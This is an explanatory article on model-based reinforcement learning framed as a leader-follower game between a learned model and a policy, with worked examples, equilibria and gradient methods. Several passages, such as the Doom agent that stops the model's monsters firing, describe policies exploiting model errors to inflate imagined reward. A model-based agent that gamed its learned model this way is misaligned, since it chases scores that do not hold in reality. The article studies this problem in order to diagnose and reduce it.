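# Model-based reinforcement learning as a Stackelberg game between model and policy

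## Learned models, policies and leader-follower games

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. Model-free methods improve the agent's behaviour directly from this experience. Model-based methods use the experience to fit a model that predicts what each action leads to, then improve the behaviour using steps simulated by the model. The agent can practise on these simulated steps without acting in the real environment, so it usually needs fewer real ones.

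According to *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026), state-of-the-art model-based methods train the policy, the rule that picks actions, on trajectories that the model generates, without using the real environment during those updates. The model in turn learns from data that some policy collected, so the two depend on each other. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar, 2020) proposed treating them as players in a game where one moves first and the other replies.

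### States, returns and the model's loss

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward function R(s, a), a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, also called the dynamics of the environment, and its model P̂(s′ | s, a) is an estimate of them. Much of the theory assumes that the agent knows the reward function, which is often far easier to learn than the dynamics.

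A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The expected return is called the real return, J(π), when the policy runs in the environment and the imagined return, Ĵ(π), when it runs in the model. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, that is about 100 steps, and if every reward is between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100.

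A policy's visitation distribution describes how often each state-action pair occurs when the policy runs in the environment. A common version, (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), gives later steps less weight. The real return is then the average reward under this distribution, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

The agent trains the model by collecting triples (s, a, s′) and adjusting the model to raise the average of log P̂(s′ | s, a), the log-likelihood it assigns to the observed next state. With plenty of data, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P log(P/P̂), averaged over the states and actions in the data, because the two objectives differ only by a term for the environment's randomness, which does not depend on the model. When the predictions are Gaussian with a fixed variance, the loss reduces to squared error.

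Theorists often prefer total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences |P − P̂| over next states. A distance of 0.01 means that one per cent of the model's probability would have to move to other next states to match the true distribution. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), so a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation. But a model with a small average error over one set of states can still have large errors on another.

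### How far a small error can carry

The simulation lemma turns prediction error into error about returns. Suppose that the model's total variation error is at most e for every state and action, and that no reward is larger than Rmax in size. Then for every policy

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ 2γeRmax / (1 − γ)².

Rajeswaran and colleagues give a short proof. The same policy starts from the same state in the environment and in the model, and the first reward is identical. The distributions over the next state differ by at most e, and no state is worth more than Rmax/(1 − γ), so this one step of error changes the value by at most 2γeRmax/(1 − γ). If G is the largest possible gap between the two values, the gap from the next state onward adds at most γG. Therefore G ≤ 2γeRmax/(1 − γ) + γG, and solving for G gives the lemma. The horizon enters the bound twice because an error can send the agent to a state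 that is bad for a long time and because there are many steps at which an error can occur.

With γ = 0.99, e = 0.01 and Rmax = 1, the lemma's bound is 198. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two returns can never differ by more than 100, so the bound adds no information. If rewards can be as low as −1, returns can differ by up to 200, and the bound is only 2 below that maximum.

Some of that weakness comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, start from a version for rewards between 0 and 1, whose constant is half as large and which gives 99 here. They point out that the recursion charges for a fresh one per cent of misplaced probability at every step, even after the model's trajectory has already parted from the real one. Probability can only go astray once. Tracking how much the two state distributions still overlap (at least (1 −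 e)ᵗ after t steps) yields the exact worst case when the rewards are known:

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)).

For the same numbers this is 100 − 50.25 = 49.75. A process with two states attains this bound. In the environment, state 1 gives a reward of 1 and always leads back to itself, for a return of 100. In the model, each step from state 1 has a one per cent chance of leading to state 2, which gives no reward and has no exit, so the predicted return is 50.25. Even with the best possible guarantee, then, a model that is 99 per cent right about each step can misjudge a policy's return by about half of the maximum. This is a worst case, and typical errors may partly cancel. But the lemma also assumes that the error is small everywhere, which is rarely true of learned models.

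### Where learned models go wrong

A model tends to be accurate where it has data. As the policy improves, it visits different states, and the model has to predict in places it was not fitted to, a problem called distribution shift. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) discusses a version of the simulation lemma that accounts for this shift. Its bound has one term for the model's error on the data and another, with twice the coefficient, that grows with the divergence between the new policy and the policy that collected the data. An accurate model is therefore not enough if the policy moves far from the data, and training is usually meant to move it away from the data.

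Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, measured the effect in a video game where two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers. The initial model learned from games played by an existing neural network, by scripted bots and at random. On games of that kind it predicted the right number of tower falls. On the games of a policy trained inside the model, it predicted 1.79 times the real number, and after 200 time steps its errors about the health of heroes and towers were worse than if it had simply predicted no change. Retraining on the policy's newest real games cut the ratio to 1.16. To see what the repair was worth, Kieto froze each version and trained the same starting policy in it. The policies won 58.2 per cent of real games with the retrained model and 49.0 per cent with the old one. (These figures are for one side of the map against one opponent; from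 the other side the policy won nothing.)

That repair was possible because the learning was online, meaning the agent kept collecting data from the environment as it trained. In offline learning the dataset is fixed, and the model typically stays fixed too after an initial round of fitting. Wei and colleagues note that offline methods therefore need another safeguard, such as a penalty on uncertain model predictions. Online learning requires exploration, which is not always practical, since a failed experiment with a real robot may be expensive or dangerous.

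Distribution shift alone would make the model overestimate return in some places and underestimate it in others. A policy trained for imagined return is drawn to the overestimates, which is called model exploitation. The best-known case is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which fitted a model once, to 10,000 rounds of random play in a scenario from the game Doom where monsters throw fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived. In early experiments the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing and even put out fireballs as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. With the randomness of the model's predictions turned nearly off, the trained agent survived 2,086 steps on average in the model but 193 in the real game, where random actions lasted 210. This last result is not due only to the policy, because at that setting the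 model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent trained without fireballs.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a theoretical paper from 2026, uses a stricter definition, under which a model is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the environment. For finite sets of states and actions, the paper proves that this is almost unavoidable. If the set of available policies is rich enough (for example, all policies that choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities), every model is exploitable unless it reproduces the environment's ranking exactly or rates all policies equal. Many such reversals are tiny, so the paper also considers when no reversal can exceed a chosen tolerance in both the model and the environment. With an error of 0.01, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 1, this holds for effective horizons of at most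 11 steps. The exact bound above gives the same result, since at 11 steps it is 11 − 10 = 1. A discount of 0.99 gives an effective horizon about nine times as long.

Model exploitation is not inevitable in practice, though. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a few steps ahead in a learned model and replans after every real step. On a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, it found only small differences between predicted and actual returns, probably because of the short horizon and constant replanning.

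Another difficulty is that the model is trained to maximize likelihood and the policy to maximize reward, and improving the first need not improve the second. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In one experiment, they took a good model of cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and searched for small changes to its last layer that would lower the reward of a controller planning with it, while heavily penalizing any loss of likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood on held-out data rose slightly. The experiment shows that a model with better likelihood can produce worse control, but because they searched for such a model deliberately, it does not show how often ordinary training finds one. Wei and colleagues later found 46 papers that propose remedies, many of which change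 the model's training objective.

### Moving first

If the model's objective can be chosen and the policy responds to whatever model it gets, the outcome depends on both objectives and on the order in which the two learners adapt. In game theory, a best response is a choice that is optimal for one player given the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a small game to show how order can matter. Each cell of the table below lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

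| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose both players choose simultaneously. Top gives the row player a higher payoff than Bottom whatever the column player does, so the row player picks Top. The column player's best response is Left, so the only Nash equilibrium is (Top, Left), with payoffs (2, 1).

The outcome changes if the row player commits first and the column player sees that choice before replying. After Top, the column player still replies Left, and the row player gets 2. After Bottom, the column player replies Right, and the row player gets 3. So the row player commits to Bottom, and the outcome is (3, 1). This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The player who commits first is the leader, and the one who replies is the follower. The outcome also depends on who leads. If the column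 player leads instead, the outcome goes back to (2, 1), because the row player answers both Left and Right with Top.

The commitment has to be binding, because once the column player has chosen Right, the row player would rather switch to Top and collect 4, and a column player who expected the switch would not have chosen Right. Garrido-Merchán shows that the row player can earn even more, 3.5, by committing to a coin flip between the rows, provided the column player breaks the resulting tie in the row player's favour. He adds that a leader who cannot randomise gains nothing from leading, but that is not true of the game in the table, where committing to Bottom alone raises the row player's payoff from 2 to 3.

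In general, a leader with choice x and payoff u, facing a follower with choice y and payoff v, solves

maximise u(x, y\*(x)) over x, where y\*(x) maximises v(x, y) over y.

A Stackelberg game is also called a bilevel optimisation problem because one optimisation is nested inside another. When the players are a learned model and a policy, x and y are the parameters of the two networks, and either network can be the leader.

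### Three tests of an honest model

A model is honest if its predictions depend on how the environment behaves, and not on how they affect either player's score. It can fail this condition in several ways, and it helps to test for each separately.

1. **Accuracy where the policy goes.** Take the model's loss, but average it over the visitation distribution of the current policy and not over old data. Kieto's first model passed on its training games and failed here.
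2. **The return gap.** Subtract the real return from the imagined return of the same policy. A positive gap means that the model is optimistic, a negative one that it is cautious.
3. **Incentives.** Ask whether the model could improve its own score by steering the policy somewhere convenient, or by flattering it, that is, by predicting more reward than the environment will deliver.

A model can pass the accuracy test and still have a large return gap, because an error of one per cent per step can compound into half the return. A gap is not always harmful, since a model that overstated every policy's return by the same amount would fail the second test but still rank all policies correctly. In the Doom experiments, increasing the randomness of the predictions turned the gap from large and positive to negative. At one setting, the agent averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real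 game, the best real score of any setting tried.

The gap also can't be seen from inside the model. In two of Kieto's training runs, the policy repeatedly climbed to about 30 real wins in 60 games, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates. Over the collapse he examined, the imagined reward correlated only weakly with real wins (0.23). The real numbers of kills and deaths tracked wins closely (above 0.8) because the policy was learning to avoid fights, which only real games could reveal.

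The incentive test concerns the objective more than any single prediction, and a model can pass the other two tests perfectly and still fail this one. For example, a delivery robot might choose between an empty corridor, with a real return of 5, and a crowded hall, with a real return of 10. A model can predict the corridor perfectly, but people in the hall are less predictable, and the best model the robot can learn has a loss of 0.2 there. With that model, the policy goes through the hall. A second model wrongly predicts that the hall is blocked, so the policy takes the corridor. This model's loss on the states the policy visits is zero, and the imagined and real returns are both 5. If models are scored by their loss on the states the policy visits, the second model scores better than the first, even though the robot earns half as much reward.

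## The game between an accurate model and a reward-seeking policy

The delivery robot's second model scored well because its mistake about the hall changed the robot's route. A model can profit from such a mistake only if the policy replies to it. In the basic game that Rajeswaran and colleagues define, neither player moves first. Each treats the other's choice as fixed and optimises its own objective:

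- The policy π maximises its imagined return, Ĵ(π).
- The model P̂ minimises its prediction error, which is the KL divergence between P and P̂ averaged over the visitation distribution of π in the environment.

The model's payoff is neutral, meaning that only accuracy counts and imagined return does not enter. (The visitation distribution here gives every time step of an episode equal weight, with no discounting.)

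### One safe action and one risky one

The game between model and policy is neither zero-sum, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, nor fully cooperative, where the players share a single payoff. A small example shows why.

In each round an agent picks one of two actions. The safe action pays 0.5. The risky action pays 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so it pays 0.8 on average. The agent knows what the safe action pays, so its model is a single number q, the predicted chance that the risky action succeeds. The policy is also a single number p, the probability of taking the risky action. Then:

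- imagined return = 0.5(1 − p) + qp
- real return = 0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p
- model's loss = p × [0.8 ln(0.8/q) + 0.2 ln(0.2/(1 − q))]

The bracket in the last line is the KL divergence. It is zero when q = 0.8 and positive for any other q.

Suppose the policy always takes the risky action and the model predicts q = 0.6. Correcting q to 0.8 cuts the model's loss from 0.09 to zero and raises the imagined return from 0.6 to 0.8. Both players gain, so the game is not zero-sum. Now suppose the model starts at q = 0.9. Correcting it to 0.8 still lowers the model's loss, from 0.04 to zero, but the imagined return falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so the game is not cooperative either. The players' interests agree when the model underestimates the return of the actions the policy takes, and conflict when it overestimates that return.

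### Two kinds of equilibrium

The policy's best response is always to take the risky action if q is above 0.5 and never to take it if q is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every p does equally well. The model's best response is q = 0.8 whenever p is above zero. If p = 0, there are no risky outcomes to predict, so the loss is zero for every q and every q is a best response. The game therefore has two kinds of Nash equilibrium.

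| | Always risky | Never risky |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of success, q | 0.8 | anything from 0 to 0.5 |
| Model's loss | 0 | 0 |
| Imagined return | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Real return | 0.8 | 0.5 |

An agent that never takes the risky action earns 0.3 less per round than it could. Its model is still perfectly accurate on the actions the policy takes, and the gap between imagined and real return is zero. The model's error does not reduce its loss, which would also be zero at q = 0.8. The model therefore passes all three tests of honesty. Its only error is about the risky action, and because the policy never takes that action, there are no data to test the prediction against.

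Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define it as one in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and the beliefs are correct along the path of play but may be wrong off it. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call false beliefs about off-path play "superstitions". Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, credits Battigalli with introducing the idea independently in 1987, as "conjectural equilibrium". Here, the whole agent is one player and the environment is the other. The model holds the agent's beliefs, and the policy is its strategy. When the model's loss is zero, a Nash equilibrium between model and policy is a self-confirming equilibrium between agent and environment, but the definition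 doesn't require the agent's strategy to be the best one available. Strictly, the always-risky equilibrium is self-confirming too, but the term matters more for the other kind, where the data never contradict the model and a better policy goes untried.

The set of equilibria depends on what the agent can observe. If it could watch someone else take the risky action in the rounds when it played safe, and the model's loss counted those outcomes, q would have to settle at 0.8 and only the good equilibrium would remain. Similarly, Formenti proves in general that more informative feedback shrinks the set of equilibrium actions for players who doubt their own models.

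### How far an equilibrium policy can fall short

In larger problems, the players reach an equilibrium only approximately, if at all. (In the experiments of Rajeswaran and colleagues, letting both learners update simultaneously was slow or unstable.) Their main theorem therefore covers approximate equilibria. Suppose that the model's loss under π is at most ε_M at every time step, and that no other policy's imagined return beats that of π by more than ε_π. Let π\* be the policy with the highest real return. Adding and subtracting the two imagined returns splits the shortfall of π into three parts:

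J(π\*) − J(π) = [J(π\*) − Ĵ(π\*)] + [Ĵ(π\*) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)].

From left to right, these are the transfer error, the planning error and the model error on visited states.

**Planning error** is how much better π\* does than π inside the model. It is at most ε_π, by assumption.

**Model error on visited states** is the return gap of π. Rajeswaran and colleagues bound it with a version of the simulation lemma that needs the model to be accurate only where π goes, rather than everywhere. Let e be the largest average total variation error, at any time step, over the states and actions that π reaches in the environment. If π runs in the environment and in the model from the same start, each step adds at most e to the distance between the two state distributions, because the distance from earlier steps cannot grow by itself. After t steps the distance is at most te. Weighting step t by (1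 − γ)γᵗ and summing gives a distance of at most γe/(1 − γ) between the discounted visitation distributions. Multiplying by 2Rmax/(1 − γ) bounds the difference in return by 2γeRmax/(1 − γ)², the same expression as in the simulation lemma. Pinsker's inequality then allows √ε_M in place of e.

**Transfer error** is how much the model underestimates the expected return of the best policy, π\*. It is at most 2Rmax·D/(1 − γ), where D is the total variation distance between the discounted visitation distributions of π\* in the environment and in the model.

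Together these give the theorem:

J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ ε_π + 2γ√ε_M·Rmax/(1 − γ)² + 2Rmax·D/(1 − γ).

More computation reduces the planning error. More data from π reduces the model error, provided the network is large enough to represent the dynamics. Randomness in the environment doesn't prevent the model error from reaching zero, because the KL divergence is zero when the predicted probabilities are right. But the guarantee improves slowly. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the model error term is 19,800√ε_M, so guaranteeing that model error lowers the return by at most one point requires ε_M to be below about 2.6 billionths. The theorem also needs a small loss at every time step, which a small average does not ensure. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, the loss at a single early step can be up to 1,000 times the average. Rajeswaran and colleagues consider this only a slightly stronger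 assumption and easy to check, because developers usually store trajectories with their time steps.

Neither remedy reduces the transfer error. The best policy may spend its time in states that π never reaches, and more data from π would not include those states. Better planning inside the model does not help if the model wrongly predicts that those states are poor. Rajeswaran and colleagues call this term unavoidable in the search for a globally optimal policy, and note that model-free methods have a similar one. In their abstract, they say more simply that the policy is near-optimal at equilibrium, which is true only when D is small.

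The safe-or-risky game shows how large the transfer error can be. In the never-risky equilibrium with q = 0.3, the best policy earns 0.8 in the real environment but only 0.3 in the model, so the transfer error is 0.5. The planning error is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, because the best policy earns less in the model than the current one does. The model error on visited states is zero, so the three errors add up to the shortfall of 0.3.

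Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest starting episodes from a wide range of states, so that the data include states the current policy would not reach by itself. This helps when the agent lacks data about some states, but it would not help in the safe-or-risky game, which has only one state and where the agent lacks data about an action. They add that the theorem also applies if π\* is only the best policy in the neighbourhood of π, for which the model should transfer better. This guarantee is weaker because the best nearby policy may be only slightly better than π. In the safe-or-risky game, a policy that takes the risky action one per cent of the time is close to one that never does, and it earns only 0.003 more.

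### Which mistakes the data correct

The theorem measures transfer error as a distance, so it doesn't show the error's sign. In the exact decomposition, transfer error adds to the shortfall only if the model underestimates the best policy's return, and model error on visited states adds to it only if the model overestimates the current policy's return. Either mistake can still increase the shortfall when planning is good. New data correct the overestimate but may never correct the underestimate, because it concerns a policy the agent isn't following.

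In the example, let q be the share of successes among all recorded tries of the risky action. The agent takes the risky action if q is at least 0.5 or if it has no records yet.

The first case is false optimism. The true chance of success is now 0.3, so playing safe is best, but the model starts with ten old records, nine of them successes. The agent takes the risky action until failures outnumber successes, which means the lead of successes over failures has to fall from 8 to −1. Each try lowers the lead by 0.4 on average, so this takes 22.5 tries on average and is certain to happen eventually. Each try yields 0.2 less reward on average than playing safe, so the agent loses about 4.5 in total before it correctly switches to playing safe for good.

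Suppose the true chance is 0.8 again and the agent starts with no records. Let r be the probability that failures ever outnumber successes. This can happen in two ways. The first try fails, with probability 0.2, or it succeeds and the agent later loses that one-success lead and then falls one behind, each with probability r. Hence r = 0.2 + 0.8r², and the relevant solution is r = 0.25. So in one run out of four, early failures push q below 0.5. The agent then stops taking the risky action, so q never changes again. The agent loses 0.3 in every later round, and its total loss grows without limit.

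This rule, which always takes the action that looks best on current data, is the greedy algorithm. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out when it gets stuck on an inferior action. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it does not know, although it may know something about how they are related. The paper defines a "decoy" as an alternative model of the rewards that ranks an inferior action as best but gives that action's average reward correctly. In the example, a model in which the risky action succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the safe action yields 0.5 is a decoy, because the safe action is best in that model and really does yield 0.5.

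Slivkins and colleagues study the greedy algorithm with a finite set of possible accounts. They prove that if there are no decoys, its total loss compared with the best action grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds. If there is a decoy, and the algorithm starts with a single sample of each action, it has a positive probability of choosing the decoy's action forever. That probability can be very small, so the theorem does not imply that most runs fail. The result extends to episodic reinforcement learning.

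Prior knowledge can remove the trap. An agent that knew the risky action's chance of success was either 0.7 or 0.8 would have no decoy to settle on. Variety in the environment can also help. Slivkins and colleagues find that the greedy algorithm succeeds in some problems where circumstances change from round to round, if rewards depend linearly on the circumstances and these are diverse enough. The agent then tries different actions without deliberately exploring.

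An agent can also reasonably stop experimenting while its belief is still wrong. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) cites earlier work on bandits and self-confirming equilibria in which agents do this optimally because experimenting would reduce their reward. For example, an agent with two rounds left might well avoid the risky action. The paper itself studies agents whose set of possible models does not include the truth. Their beliefs can stay wrong even if they keep experimenting, and their actions can affect which wrong belief they end up with. A learned model is in this position when its network is too limited to represent the environment, a case that the optimistic reading of the theorem on equilibria rules out.

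### Closed-loop identification

Control theorists studied the same problem in the 1970s. *Estimation and control in Markov chains* (Mandl, 1974) analysed a controller that repeatedly estimates an unknown system parameter from the trajectory and always applies the control that would be optimal if the current estimate were true. This approach, known as certainty equivalence, amounts to alternating best responses between a model fitted to the data so far and a policy optimised for that model.

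According to Mete, Singh and Kumar in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, Mandl showed that the estimate converges to the truth if any two candidate parameters give different predictions for every state and every action. This condition is demanding because each action alone must distinguish all the candidates. Even the safe-or-risky game violates it, since models with q = 0.3 and q = 0.8 make the same predictions for the safe action.

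Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, proved what remains true without the condition when the list of candidates is finite and includes the truth. Write θ\* for the true parameter, θ∞ for the value at which the estimate settles, and φ for the control law that goes with θ∞. Then

P(s′ | s, φ(s); θ∞) = P(s′ | s, φ(s); θ\*) for all s and s′.

As long as φ chooses the actions, the estimated system and the real one behave identically. This is called closed-loop identification because engineers call a system together with its controller a closed loop. The equation does not cover actions φ would not take, so φ need not be optimal for the real system.

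Mete and colleagues draw out a consequence for returns. Since φ is optimal for θ∞, its return there is the best that the estimated system allows. By the equation above, φ earns exactly the same in the real system, and it cannot earn more than the real optimum. So

best return under θ∞ = real return of φ ≤ best real return.

The estimate can settle on a model that understates the best possible return, but never on one that overstates it. In the example, the best possible return is 0.8, but it is only 0.5 under a model with q = 0.3. To correct this one-sided bias, *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains* (Kumar and Becker, 1982) shifts the estimate towards models with higher rewards.

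This is compatible with model exploitation, where the trouble is too much optimism, because the two cases differ in whether new data keep arriving. Ha and Schmidhuber fitted their Doom model only once, so no later play in the real game could correct it. Borkar and Varaiya's result describes the end of a process in which every action the policy takes also tests the model. A learner can suffer from both problems in turn. It may exploit the model's errors early on, while the model lags behind the policy, and later be too cautious about whatever the policy has stopped trying.

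Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, argue that current agents such as DreamerV3 and STORM have the same identification problem, because they also separate fitting the model from training the policy. The argument is by analogy, since the 1979 theorem covers a finite list of candidates with a fixed control law for each, not neural networks. These agents also get a bonus for keeping their actions somewhat random, which makes the problem less severe. If the agent in the example had to take each action at least five per cent of the time, the never-risky equilibrium would disappear. Fitting the model to the outcomes would give q = 0.8, and the policy would then take the risky action 95 per cent of the time and earn 0.785 on average. Random actions are much less effective when the reward comes only after a long sequence of correct choices. If an agent with two actions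 needs 20 particular choices in a row, choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues also say that such randomness is often insufficient when rewards are sparse.

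## How a leader learns when the follower responds

A leader, unlike the players in the basic game between model and policy, has to account for how the follower will respond to its choices. Neural networks learn by taking small steps along a gradient, so a leader that is a neural network needs a gradient that includes the effect of the follower's response.

### The leader's total derivative

The leader chooses x to minimize its loss f(x, y), and the follower chooses y to minimize its loss g(x, y). Changing the sign of a payoff turns it into a loss. Subscripts mark partial derivatives, so f_x is the rate at which f changes with x while y stays fixed, and g_yx is the rate at which g_y changes with x.

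The follower's best response y\*(x) shifts as x changes. By the chain rule, the leader's loss then changes at the rate

df/dx = f_x + f_y · dy\*/dx.

This is the leader's total derivative. Its second part, the implicit term, is the rate at which the follower's reply changes as the leader changes, multiplied by the rate at which the leader's loss changes with that reply.

There is usually no formula for y\*, since it is the result of a whole training run. But at a best response the follower cannot improve by a small change, so g_y = 0. This holds along the whole curve of replies, so the derivative of g_y along the curve is zero as well:

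g_yx + g_yy · dy\*/dx = 0, and therefore dy\*/dx = −g_yx / g_yy.

The implicit function theorem justifies this step when g is smooth and g_yy is not zero, because the replies then form a single smooth curve near the current point. For a network with many parameters, g_yy is a matrix called the Hessian, and instead of dividing by it we multiply by its inverse.

For example, suppose the follower picks b to minimise (b − a)², and the leader picks a to minimise (a − 1)² + b². The follower's best reply is b = a. The formula also gives db/da = 1, because g_yy = 2 and g_yx = −2. The total derivative of the leader's loss is therefore 2(a − 1) + 2b, which equals 4a − 2 when b = a. It is zero at a = 0.5, where the leader's loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

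The first-order approximation leaves out the implicit term and keeps only 2(a − 1), which is zero at a = 1. There the follower chooses b = 1 and the leader's loss is 1. This is also the Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, since a = 1 is the leader's best response to every b, so the leader gains nothing from moving first. If the leader starts at a = 0 and takes small steps, its loss falls from 1 to 0.5 at the optimum and then rises back to 1, although each step would have lowered the loss if b had stayed fixed.

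### Why the follower has to learn faster

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2020), in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, turned the total derivative into a learning rule. With step sizes η₁ for the leader and η₂ for the follower, each round makes two updates:

- x ← x − η₁ (f_x − f_y · g_yx / g_yy)
- y ← y − η₂ g_y

The rule is meant to reach a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. At such a point the leader's total derivative and the follower's gradient are both zero, and both second derivatives are positive (the leader's taken along the curve of replies), so each player is at a local minimum. Fiez and colleagues prove that players who start close enough to such an equilibrium converge to it with probability one, even with noisy gradients, provided that the noise averages out to zero, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the ratio η₁/η₂ goes to zero. For example, the step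 sizes in round k could be 1/k for the leader and 1/k^0.6 for the follower. By round 10,000 the follower's step size is about 40 times the leader's.

This guarantee is local, and it doesn't specify how close to an equilibrium the rule must start. In zero-sum games, only these equilibria attract the rule. In general games, which include the neutral game between model and policy, the rule may also settle at other points.

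The follower has to be faster because the formula for dy\*/dx is only correct at a best response. Suppose the follower still copies the leader, but the leader now minimises 2b² − a². Once b = a, this loss is a², so the leader should choose a = 0. The leader's update uses −2a + 4b, and the 4b term can't outweigh the −2a term if b lags too far behind a. For small steps, the pair spirals in towards zero if the follower's step size is larger than the leader's, and outwards if it is smaller. The first-order rule keeps only −2a, which pushes a away from zero however fast the follower learns.

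The implicit term also takes computing time. For a follower with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Programs avoid building this matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the Hessian's product with one vector at a time. Fiez and colleagues used this method to train an image generator and report that it is workable with millions of parameters.

### Timescales without the implicit term

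Rajeswaran and colleagues write down the total derivative for the game between model and policy, but their algorithms drop the implicit term. They give the follower many gradient steps to bring it close to a best response, then update the leader slowly using the first-order approximation. They note that this approximation has worked in other areas, such as meta-learning, and leave the implicit term to future work.

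They also say an advantage of the Stackelberg form is that the leader's loss shows whether training is making progress. This holds for an algorithm that follows the total derivative, but with the first-order rule, the leader's loss can double on the way to the resting point, as it does in the copying example between a = 0.5 and a = 1.

Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, criticised the 2020 algorithms for approximating Stackelberg learning by having each player follow its individual gradient at a different speed. The copying example supports their criticism, since the follower there replies perfectly at every step and the leader still ends up at the Nash point.

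They tested the full derivative on actor-critic methods, in which a policy (the actor) learns from a second network (the critic) that estimates its return. The policy depends on the critic's predictions much as it depends on an environment model's predictions in model-based reinforcement learning. In one small example, the actor picks a number θ and receives a reward of −θ²/5, while the critic can only predict rewards of the form wθ. The critic's best response is w = −θ/5, which predicts the reward at θ exactly. But the critic's prediction changes at the rate −θ/5, half the true rate of −2θ/5, and the implicit term supplies the other half. When each player learned from its individual gradient, their parameters cycled before settling. With the full derivative, the parameters went almost directly to the solution.

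The gains on standard control tasks depended on the method:

- **Basic actor-critic.** On each of four tasks, the best results came from combining the full derivative with many critic updates per actor update. On cartpole, the full derivative with a single critic update beat the ordinary method with 80.
- **DDPG,** which learns a policy without randomness. The version with the actor as leader was clearly better on all four tasks.
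- **SAC,** which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. The advantage was much less apparent.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that SAC's bonus already makes the game easier to solve with individual gradients. The algorithms of Rajeswaran and colleagues include a similar bonus, so the shortcut may harm them less than you would expect from the copying example. Training with the full derivative took roughly twice as long.

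The cartpole result is the clearest evidence for the implicit term, because the term was heavily damped on the other tasks. Zheng and colleagues add a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal to keep the inverse stable. With λ = 0 the leader follows the total derivative, and as λ grows the update approaches the first-order rule. They used λ = 0 on cartpole and λ = 500 on the continuous tasks. In the copying example, the leader would settle at a = (2 + λ)/(4 + λ), which is 0.996 for λ = 500, almost the Nash point. A critic's loss may curve far more sharply than the follower's loss in that example, in which case the same λ would damp the term less.

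Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, instead use the Nyström method to approximate the Hessian from a sample of its columns. They nest the critic's training inside the actor's and prove that, with high probability, the algorithm converges in polynomial time to a point that meets the necessary conditions for a local equilibrium. The proof assumes a linear form for the critic's objective, which deep networks do not have.

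### When leaving it out does no harm

The implicit term is a product, so it vanishes if either factor is zero. The factor f_y is zero when the follower either minimises or maximises the leader's loss, because then g = f or g = −f, and g_y = 0 at the best response. In both cases the total derivative is f_x, and the first-order rule is exact. Economists call this result the envelope theorem, and Danskin's theorem covers the case where the follower opposes the leader.

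The implicit term can be zero even when the follower responds strongly to the leader. If the follower still copies the leader but the leader's loss becomes (a − 1)² + (b − a)², the follower minimises the only part of this loss that it can affect. Its reply still moves one for one with a, but the implicit term is 2(b − a), which is zero when b = a. Both rules lead to a = 1 and a loss of zero.

The argument assumes that the follower has reached its best response. Garrido-Merchán gives a zero-sum example where it has not. The leader's payoff is xy and the follower's is −xy. Both x and y start at 0.5, and the players take gradient steps of size 0.1. After 50 steps, their distance from the solution at (0, 0) has grown from 0.707 to 0.907. If the leader anticipates just one of the follower's steps, the distance shrinks to 0.502.

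Learning can converge even when the leader's partial and total derivatives agree only approximately. *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games* (2025) studies a leader facing an infinitely large population of similar followers, and proves convergence under a condition called gradient alignment, which requires part of the leader's gradient to approximate the whole. The copying example violates this condition between a = 0.5 and a = 1, where following the total derivative lowers a but following the partial derivative raises it.

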